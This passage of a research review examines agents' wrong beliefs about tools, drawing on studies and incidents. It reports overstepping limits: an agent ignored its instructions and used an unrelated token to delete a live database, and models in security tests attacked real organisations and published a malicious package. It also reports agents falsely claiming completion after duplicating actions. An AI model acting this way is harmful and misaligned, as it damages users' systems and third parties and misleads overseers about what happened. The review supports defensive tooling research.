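These experiments gave agents very different chances of discovering a mistake. In the skills study, the agent could often read the script, run it and inspect the output. In the documentation experiments, it could use the remaining names and the error messages from bad calls. In SilentProbe, it had only a success code and an empty list. The model's ability made a large difference in the skills study, where DeepSeek followed the mistakes less than half as often as Haiku, but almost no difference on the department parameter, where every model failed.

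Whether an empty list is a clue depends on what the agent knows about the world. Suppose it thinks there is a probability m that the service doesn't recognise its search term, in which case the result will be empty. If the service does recognise the term, there is a probability q that the result is empty because nobody matches. After seeing an empty result, the agent should put the probability of an unrecognised term at

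m / (m + (1 − m)q)

Suppose m, the chance that the service doesn't recognise a search term, is 10%. For engineers at US companies, q, the chance that a working search finds no one, is tiny, say 1 in 10,000, so an empty result makes it 99.9% likely that the service didn't recognise the term. For vice presidents at one small company, q might be 50%, and an empty result raises the probability only to about 18%. Most of the SilentProbe requests were like the first example, so the agents that reported no engineers in the United States ignored a strong clue that the search had failed. An agent with a narrower request would have had almost no such clue.

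Correcting an error also requires different information from noticing it. An agent that rightly distrusts an empty result still needs the accepted term, which it can get only from the developer, an informative error or a lucky guess. Without one of these, the best it can do is tell the user that the search may have failed. Other experiments on failed calls suggest that agents do report failures if the response reveals them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that whether an agent made something up depended almost entirely on whether the response signalled the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found that agents made up answers when they received partial data but reported honestly after outright refusals.

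An agent can sometimes find its own evidence that a result is wrong. Li and colleagues suggest repeating an empty search without the filter, a shortened version of their own test. If the unfiltered search finds millions of people, the filter is suspect. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) moves such checks into the harness, so the language model doesn't have to decide alone whether to trust a result. An extra search adds a little time and expense. Repeating a call is riskier when the tool changes something, because the agent may carry out the action twice.

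## Wrong beliefs about what an action changes

An agent that misreads an empty search result gives its user a wrong answer, which the user can still question. When a tool changes something, any damage is done before the agent reads the result. Before using such a tool, the agent most needs to be right about how far the action reaches, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the system is live or a test copy.

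An agent can't always tell from a tool's description or MCP annotation what a call will affect or whether it can be undone. That often depends on the call's arguments and where it runs, while the description and annotation cover the tool as a whole. In April 2026, the hosting company Railway kept a deleted volume (a virtual disk) for 48 hours if the customer deleted it in the dashboard, but erased it immediately if the request came through the API. A command that compares two databases can be harmless or can empty one of them, depending on which address goes into which field. The agent therefore has to check these details before it acts, and three incidents from 2026 suggest what happens when it doesn't.

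### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing routine work in staging, the environment where developers test changes before they go live. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway's API a `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the live database, and the request deleted it in nine seconds.

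The agent wrote the API request itself and sent it from the command line, so no tool description misled it. Its expectations about `volumeDelete` probably came from training or a guess. Reading Railway's API documentation could have corrected at least one of them. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee pointed out in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the documentation describes the deletion as permanent.

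The agent's belief about scope is harder to establish. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because the language model generated it after the deletion and could have produced an equally plausible explanation whatever had led to the call. The agent may have taken the volume for a staging volume, or may not have considered scope at all. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that agents often have a wrong model of staging and production, but this is a claim about agents in general and doesn't corroborate the reply.

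Several other things also had to go wrong:

- Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could delete any volume in the account. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.
- The API asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume immediately.
- The volume's backups disappeared along with it, which left Crane with a copy that was three months old.
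- The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and nobody had asked.

A narrower token or a delay before deletion would have made the wrong belief nearly harmless. With a correct belief, the agent presumably would not have deleted the live data. But the belief doesn't explain why an agent with a routine task was deleting volumes at all. The agent ignoring its instructions explains that better.

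Abdelwahab reports that Railway eventually recovered the whole database, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the API, as they already did for deletions made in the dashboard.

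### A comparison that emptied a database

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the second loss to 28 July. The only evidence for this loss is one developer's account. Antipov (2026) summarises the developer's Reddit post in detail in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article for a Russian security news site.

The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database toolkit Prisma that compares two versions of that structure. To compare them, Prisma may have to rebuild one version in a scratch database, called the shadow database, which it wipes first. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared entirely because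 the project's outdated migration files didn't include them.

According to Antipov's headline, Claude confused the live environment with a test one. Another explanation fits just as well: the agent knew that the address was live but believed that the command would only read from it. Prisma introduced `migrate diff` as "a read-only command" that writes nothing to the database it examines. That description doesn't cover the shadow database, a separate one that, as Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains, the command needs when it compares against a folder of migration files. An agent that had learned only the "read-only" part could pass in a live address while knowing that it was live.

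These two mistakes need different remedies. A clear label on the live database would help an agent that had mistaken it for a test copy, but not one that thought the command was harmless. Comparing the shadow address with the main one would have exposed the problem in either case.

Prisma employee Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such losses are failures of the tools rather than the agents. Prisma wipes the shadow database on every run without asking for confirmation, so entering a live database's address in that field is enough to erase it. Madden is promoting Prisma 8, which has no shadow database, but the argument fits this case. The developer's choices also contributed, since the agent had unrestricted access to live data. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address in both fields, but Madden doubts that warnings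 help much, because agents often override them and some tools' error messages even include the flag for doing so.

The agent stopped within minutes and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

### Files at the other end of a link

The third incident has the least evidence. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September 2026, reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the Reddit post containing the claim.

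The deletion reportedly went through directory links. A directory link looks like an ordinary folder but points to a folder stored elsewhere. Some programs delete only the link, while others follow it and delete the contents of the folder it points to. An agent that clears a temporary folder containing such a link can therefore erase a project that isn't named in its command. If that is what happened, the agent acted as if the deletion would stay inside the folder it had chosen.

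| Incident | Apparent belief | Action | Actual effect | Missing check | Whose word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | The deletion affects only staging | `volumeDelete` through Railway's API | Live database deleted, later recovered | Which environment uses the volume | Founder and Railway agree on the action; only the agent's own text supports the belief |
| Personal website, July | The database is disposable, or the command only reads | `prisma migrate diff` with the live address as shadow database | 22 tables reset, most content recovered or rebuilt | Whether the two addresses match | One developer |
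| Project files, September | The deletion stays inside the chosen folder | Deletion through directory links | 48,218 files deleted | Where the links lead | One developer, in a post since removed |

### What 290 reports show

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). Of the 290 reports, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing harm from it.

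They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. One report can have several causes.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent pursued the wrong goal | 76 |
| The agent went beyond the scope of the task | 50 |
| The agent understood the task but used the tool incorrectly | 27 |
| The agent ignored an instruction or no longer had it in context | 56 |
| The agent followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
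| The harness's safeguards failed | 147 |
| The harness's fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| The user had turned off approval or approved everything | 80 |
| The approval prompt didn't show the effects | 31 |

The 27 cases of incorrect tool use are the closest to a wrong model of a tool. In one of them, the agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because a command shell reads an unescaped tilde as that directory's address. The other categories may include more wrong beliefs, since a public report shows what the agent did but rarely what it expected. The 27 cases make up 9% of the 290 reported, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often wrong models cause accidents, because people post about dramatic or puzzling losses and nobody knows how many agent runs ended without any.

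Harnesses and users often can't predict a command's effects either. In 52 reports, the harness filtered commands by their text, which is a poor guide to what they do. A rule that blocks `rm`, the usual deletion command, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. A request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show the user what the script will change.

The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the harms and attacks where its reaction was clear. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account of events in the remaining 11%. Zhong and colleagues call these false accounts lying, but the agent may have believed them. The 68% may be too high for accidents in general, because some of the attacks were meant to go unnoticed and users have more to complain about when the agent doesn't notice the harm. Still, agents could easily miss harm they cause.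 A successful deletion, for example, typically returns only a success code, which doesn't contradict a belief that the command deleted only what it should have.

Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the data was recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some of it.

### Showing effects and allowing undo

Zhong and colleagues built a remedy that doesn't require the agent to predict effects correctly. Their filesystem, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the user's real files and works as follows:

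1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stores any changes separately and leaves the real files untouched, although the agent sees them as changed.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists every file that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. The agent either continues or returns to an earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them. The agent can't apply them itself.

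Some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone even this way. YoloFS can therefore ask the user before a command reads a sensitive file. It identifies the file by its path, so rewording the command doesn't bypass the rule.

To test YoloFS, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command also did unexpected damage. In one, a code formatter deleted documentation. In some tasks the agent could see the damaging code in a short script, and in others the code was inside a compiled program whose source the agent didn't have. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a frontier model, attempted every task with and without YoloFS.

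Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before going ahead. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. For example, when a tool for checking code style deleted two files, the agent remarked that this was unusual and undid the deletion.

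In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In one, a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment behaviour. In another, an installer overwrote the project's settings, and in the third, a repair tool reset them. The agent learned from the list of changes what had happened, but still didn't recognise that it shouldn't have happened. The user could still reject the changes because they were waiting for approval.

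The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out more than it would among thousands of changed files. The test also gave the agent both the list of changes and the ability to undo them, so it can't show how much each contributed. On 112 routine file tasks, each involving a single simple operation, Claude Code needed the user's input about half as often with YoloFS as without it, and succeeded 99% of the time compared with 98%.

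YoloFS could plausibly have contained the September deletion, which involved files on the developer's machine. It would not have helped with the other two incidents, because those databases were on other companies' servers. The service itself has to provide a way to undo changes in such cases, as Railway's API now does.

### Acting before the evidence is in

YoloFS helps an agent look after it has acted. In October 2026, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents look beforehand. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 invented cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Each action a comes with a set R(a) of facts that the agent must establish first:

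Supported(a) ⟺ every r in R(a) is established before a

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The agent has to establish that this charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and confirm the amount. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count. If the agent refunds the right charge without checking, it fails the case because it reached the correct outcome by luck.

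In one part of the benchmark, the agent judges a proposed action and says whether to allow it, block it or wait. In another, it has to investigate and then carry out a single action. These are the results with each model in its own family's harness:

| Language model | Correct judgements | Single-action success | Acted too early, among runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% |
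| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the stronger models of mid-2026, acted too early about as often as the cheaper DeepSeek and Qwen models. Agents failed mainly at gathering the required evidence. Once they had all of it, every model in the table carried out the action correctly in at least 97% of such runs. In cases where the right decision was not to act, agents also made the opposite mistake and stopped before finding out why in 22% to 63% of runs, depending on the model and harness.

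Some of the early actions may be less reckless than they sound. The agents didn't see the list of required facts, so an agent could fail for skipping a check it had no strong reason to make.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Lin and colleagues took 43 single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable in each, while keeping the request and the tools the same. They tested DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, but not Claude or GPT. Removing the record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but DeepSeek and Qwen each still acted in 23 of the 43 cases, and GLM in 20. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily before it acted. In a subset of 22 cases, the researchers instead changed the record so that it ruled the action out, which led to an even larger drop in the probability of acting, of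 55 to 70 points. The agents therefore responded to evidence, but a missing record deterred them less than one that ruled the action out.

Adding a general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference. Surprisingly, when the requester said that the missing record had already been checked and was fine, the agents acted less often, in 6 cases for DeepSeek, 6 for Qwen and 10 for GLM. Lin and colleagues describe this as a response to a conflicting claim. A simpler possibility is that mentioning the record made the agent notice that it didn't have it.

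### Live systems taken for simulated ones

The best-documented cases of agents mistaking live systems for simulated ones come from security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

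In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. A model whose training data ends before then can easily find the true date suspicious.

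Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional one. Something similar happened when the same outside firm, Irregular, tested an OpenAI model. A fictional target shared its name with a real web domain, and the model attacked the real website, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2026).

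Anthropic's first report, in July, attributed the incidents largely to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the same explanation. Anthropic later withdrew its claim, writing that it shouldn't have inferred so much about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them. The same caution applies to the PocketOS confession, except that Anthropic could test its explanation by experiment.

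The researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it significantly less likely to continue.

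The researchers also showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies were much more likely to take them for signs of a real system, so Mythos 5 could evidently read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. Anthropic concludes that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. If so, a more accurate picture of the environment would have done little good. In several places, Mythos 5 had noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. That was true, but it ignored the harm to other people, which depends entirely on whether the systems are real.

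Anthropic then recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so the simulation can't measure how often they would mistake a live system for a test.

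The edited transcripts are the closest thing to a controlled test of that mistake, but they come from a few unusual runs in which the models had instructions to attack. No published experiment seems to have tested the mistake in ordinary work, for example by asking an agent to tidy up a database and varying only the signs that the database is live.

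## When an agent cannot tell whether a call took effect

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to pay an invoice. The service pays it, but the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. It would see the same timeout if the request had never reached the service, so retrying could pay the invoice twice and stopping could leave the supplier unpaid.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives the general condition. Let h and h′ be two histories of what happened in the outside world, here one with the payment and one without it. Γ(h) is what the tool's interface lets the agent see of h, and A(h) is the set of next actions that are safe after h. The agent has a problem when

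Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

In words, the two histories look the same to the agent but share no safe next action.

Better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice here, because the agent has the same information in both cases. Choosing at random doesn't help either. No action is safe after both h and h′, so the chances of a safe choice after each add up to at most 100%. An agent that never pays twice must therefore always leave the invoice unpaid when the request got lost. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes on average by better estimating which history is more likely.

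The problem arises only when an agent has to finish the task alone and the tool gives it no way to find out whether the call took effect. If the agent can look for the payment in an up-to-date list, it can tell the two histories apart. If it can ask a person, asking may be safe in both.

A tool can remedy this by revealing the state, for example through a status lookup, so that Γ(h) and Γ(h′) differ. It can also make one action safe in both cases, usually with an idempotency key, which is a label the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent still doesn't know whether its first payment succeeded, but it can resend the request with the same key and the invoice gets paid once.

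### Changing only the interface

To measure how much the interface matters, Wang kept the task, the underlying service, the failure and the language model the same and changed only what the interface offered. Three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) worked through six groups of tasks. Three of the comparisons concern actions and beliefs about their outcome:

| What went wrong | What the better interface added | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) |
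|---|---|---|
| The reply got lost after the change went through | Protection against repeats | 56.9 in duplicate effects (37.5 to 76.4) |
| A record changed, or a permission lapsed, before the agent acted | Conditions that the service checks at the moment of writing | 50.0 in unsafe commits (30.6 to 68.1) |
| The tool reported the wrong outcome | A check of the actual state | 27.8 in false final claims (18.1 to 37.5) |

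The benefit of checking the actual state depended heavily on the model. Checking cut false claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid them. GPT also gained less from the protection against duplicates. Being able to resume an interrupted call raised recovery by 100 points in all three models, as did storing the call's progress somewhere that survives a crash. Those two results were almost guaranteed, since the weaker interface lacked the feature needed to recover from the failure.

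Wang designed the tasks to trigger these failures, so the figures don't show how often they happen in ordinary use. The better interfaces also enforced some of their rules in software, so the 56.9 points don't measure how much better the models' decisions became. The safety results held up in a small replication on a real SQLite database, where the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe commits and the better ones produced none.

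### Lost replies, late requests and double deliveries

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how often agents duplicate an action under different faults. The test environment, Limbo, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and records every effect. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. The table gives the results for the six strongest, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

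| What happened | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but returned a server error | Error | 8% |
| The request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The strongest models handle the payment example from the start of this section almost perfectly if they can look up what happened, because they check after a timeout before trying again. The two weaker models in Li's main analysis, GPT-5.4-mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, still duplicated 18% of the actions whose reply got lost.

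The last two figures in the table should be read separately, although *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites them as the rate at which frontier agents repeat a write. In the 74% case, the agent sends one request and gets a normal success message, but the network duplicates the request. Only a key attached in advance can prevent that. All six models scored 74% or 75%, so the figure mostly reflects how many of Limbo's actions accept a key or are harmless to repeat.

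When a request takes effect late, the agents do repeat the action, often after checking whether the first attempt worked. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn, got a timeout, looked at the list of recent posts and posted again. The original post then appeared too, and the agent reported the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra asked the human operator after the same fault, and the announcement appeared only once. Across all late requests, GPT-6 Astra made duplicates in 25% of episodes and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. The intervals around these rates are wide but don't overlap.

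Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. If an agent always finishes the task within T seconds of the timeout when the original request is lost, it must do so by sending the request again. But the original might not be lost, and might instead take effect after more than T + λ seconds, where λ is the delay before a new record shows up in a search. Until the agent resends, it sees exactly what it would see if the request were lost, so it resends, and the original later takes effect too.

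Some agents tried waiting, but formed an inaccurate model of the tool from an accurate description. Limbo's ticket search, for example, is described as lagging by up to two minutes, which is the delay between a ticket's creation and its appearance in the search. Agents treated it as the time to wait after the error. But if a request takes effect after 90 seconds and the ticket takes another 120 seconds to appear, a search at three minutes still finds nothing. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then resent the request created a duplicate.

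Removing the notes about such delays raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34% in matched episodes. Adding a warning to each action that it wasn't idempotent left the rate about the same, at 24%. The agents probably knew that already, but they had no information about how long a request could be in transit.

Agents duplicated only 13% of actions on a service with no lookup, compared with about 30% where they could check, because they asked the operator instead of trusting search results that didn't yet show the effect. However, only one of Limbo's platforms lacked a lookup. Its operator also always answered truthfully, so asking might work less well in practice.

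The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, so users would rarely learn of the duplicates from it. Benchmarks can miss such mistakes too. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted errors that didn't show whether a change had gone through. They added their own check for mishandled retries because a run can mishandle a retry and still pass the benchmark's original test. The weaker models among the 16 they tested failed 34% of the tasks they would otherwise have passed.

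### Keys and retries

In another of Li's experiments, every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. Agents weren't told to use the keys but attached one in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across four models. None of the 432 retries that reused a late request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates of late requests came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

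Waiting can work as well as keys, but only if the delay has a short, known limit. When late requests always took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes right, slightly better than keys. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour got 84% right and took about 50 minutes per episode. Keys attached by the harness got 94% right in a minute and a half.

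Agents can also misunderstand which key makes a retry safe. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) told OpenAI models that a request had timed out and that only its original key made a retry safe. GPT-5.6 Luna reused that key in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also listed a second, useless key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40 decisions and tried the useless one in 11. When the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly 39 times. The rules were the same each time, so the suggestive label had overridden the explicit explanation. Luna had similar trouble with other wordings, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly in all 40 decisions under every label. All three models ran with reasoning off.

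*RetryBench* also gives a useful test, by which a retry is justified only if a valid key protects it or the agent has evidence that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. By this standard, a retry can be wrong even if it works. A search that finds no record doesn't provide the required evidence if its results may be out of date.

The damage from an unjustified retry depends on the tool. In *UndoBench* (2026), retrying after a lost reply duplicated the effect in all 400 trials of five workflows that had no protection against duplicates. Retrying never duplicated the effect in a database task, because the database rejected the same change the second time.

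Harnesses often handle retries themselves. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper that checks the actual state before it allows a retry. At the highest fault rate, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another. These results overstate the wrapper's benefit, because the comparison agent, a small Gemini model, was told to retry without checking. In Li's tests, a similar wrapper made almost no difference for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which already checked.

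Silently retrying failed calls is a bad idea for a harness when the actions aren't safe to repeat. In Li's tests, silent retries cut the share of episodes with each action done exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the harness had already duplicated the action before the model saw any error. A more cautious harness can also make duplicates more common. When GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would verify before any identical retry, it asked the operator for help less often, and its duplicates on late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

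### Eight ways a workflow can go wrong

Paying twice is only one way to mishandle an unknown outcome. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, published a catalogue of eight anomalies in September 2026:

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | After a timeout, the agent pays again and both payments go through |
| Missing effect | After a timeout, the agent assumes it has paid and closes the order, but it hasn't |
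| Orphaned compensation | After a timeout, the agent issues a refund without knowing whether it paid |
| Residue | The agent abandons a trip but can't cancel the non-refundable flight |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before its approval, which a manager then denies |
| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room, and another part of the workflow cancels the booking |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same file |
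| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the company later withdraws |

The top three rows are the three ways to act on an unknown outcome: repeat the action, assume it worked, or undo it. Waiting or asking doesn't cause such damage by itself, but it leaves the task unfinished. Databases that work together have a procedure for settling an unknown outcome after a crash, but a third-party tool doesn't, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to resolve it.

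Trofimov and Novikov then looked at what information agents get about these risks from tool annotations. They collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in the official MCP registry, without calling any of the tools. Of these tools, 26.0% had no annotations, and another 39.9% were all annotated as read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open to the outside world.

One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and put all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher, the share with no annotations rises to 47.2% and the common combination falls to 7.3%. These figures are a better guide to what developers in general do. The census covers only servers that Trofimov and Novikov could reach over the internet, and it records the tools' annotations, which may not match what the code does.

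Even accurate labels give an agent little help with retries. MCP's idempotence hint marks a tool as safe to repeat, but it doesn't supply an idempotency key, provide a way to look up an earlier call or explain how to undo one. If a tool isn't idempotent, the agent knows not to retry blindly but still can't tell whether the first call took effect. MCP has added experimental "tasks", which give the caller a reference number for checking on a long-running call. This helps, but the reply carrying the number can also get lost.

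A correct idempotence label can also mislead an agent. In an example from Li's *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026), an agent sets a value to 10, gets no reply, and retries successfully. It then sets the value to 20. If the first request was only delayed and arrives now, it sets the value back to 10. Setting the value to 10 is idempotent, but repeating it is harmless only if nothing has changed the value in between.

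Li tested three policies for calls whose reply never arrived. Retrying whenever a tool was idempotent completed nine workflows, three of them with a wrong result. Retrying only when the original call could do no harm if it took effect late completed six, all correctly. Waiting for the original reply completed none. Li chose these cases to expose the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

### Harm done while recovering

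Agents also do harm after failures they could have investigated. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, November 2026) studied agents that write blocks of code with several tool calls. A block might add a product to a cart, create an address and place an order. If the order fails, the product and address are already there, but the agent may rewrite the whole block and run it again. These failures came from ordinary errors in the agents' code, whereas the experiments above injected failures deliberately.

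In recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,917 blocks of code that had failed after at least one call meant to change something. They drew a random sample of 200, half from models released before 2025 and half from later ones. They replayed each run and saved the databases before the failed block, after it and at the end. From these they confirmed that 145 of the blocks had changed something before failing. Two language models judged whether the agent then made a change that the task didn't allow, and one of the researchers reviewed their disagreements and every harmful case.

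Of the 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 included harm, and in all 30 the damage remained at the end of the run. Weighted to represent all 1,917 blocks, the estimated share with harm is 24.6%, with an interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. The agent repeated an effect in 20 of the 30 cases, destroyed something in 4 (for example, by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled), and made a new mistake in 6, such as ordering the wrong product. Some of those new mistakes might have happened without the failure, but the study has no comparison group to check this.

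The rate is also a poor guide to current frontier agents. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for 77 of the 143 cases, most of the others come from older models, and nearly all involve the shopping app.

A simple detector that looks for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications in the sample but only 41% of all the harm, because a wrong order or a deletion may be the first call of its kind.

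Idempotency keys didn't clearly help either. In a pilot with 17 episodes, gpt-oss-20b did harm in 6 without keys, in 5 when software enforced them, and in 7 when the software also blocked calls that bypassed them. The model often gave a repeated action a new key, so the software couldn't recognise it as a repeat. Li's agents did far better with keys, but they were mostly stronger models repeating a single call, whereas an agent that rewrites a whole program has to recognise which of its new calls repeat old ones.

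The harness could instead derive the key from the call itself, treating identical calls as repeats. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 episodes it would also have matched calls that the task required. For example, an agent that adds a product to a cart, empties the cart and adds the product again makes two identical calls, and both need to take effect.

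## Trusting what a tool returns

A search engine can promptly return a false claim, and a program can print the wrong number without reporting an error. An agent's model of a tool therefore has to include how reliable the tool is, and MCP has no annotation for reliability.

Suppose an agent works out an answer on its own and a tool returns a different one. On questions like this, the agent is right with probability a and the tool with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. If one of the two answers is right, the probability that it is the tool's is

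r(1 − a) / (r(1 − a) + a(1 − r))

This is above 50% whenever r is greater than a, so the agent should side with whichever is more reliable. An agent that gets 85% of sums right without a tool should believe a calculator that is right 99.9% of the time, because the calculator will be right in 99.4% of such disagreements. If the calculator were right only half the time, it would be right in 15% of them. The result itself is also evidence about r, since a calculator that gives a negative total for two positive numbers is probably broken.

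### Adopting false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what agents do with plausible but false results. They gave 14 language models, none of them a frontier model, three tools:

- A web search, for 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the search results to support a false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
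- A sub-agent, which is a second language model that summarises a document. The researchers replaced one headline claim in each summary with a false one.
- A code executor, for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contained false content when a tool had returned it. The override rate is the adoption rate only for items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

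| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

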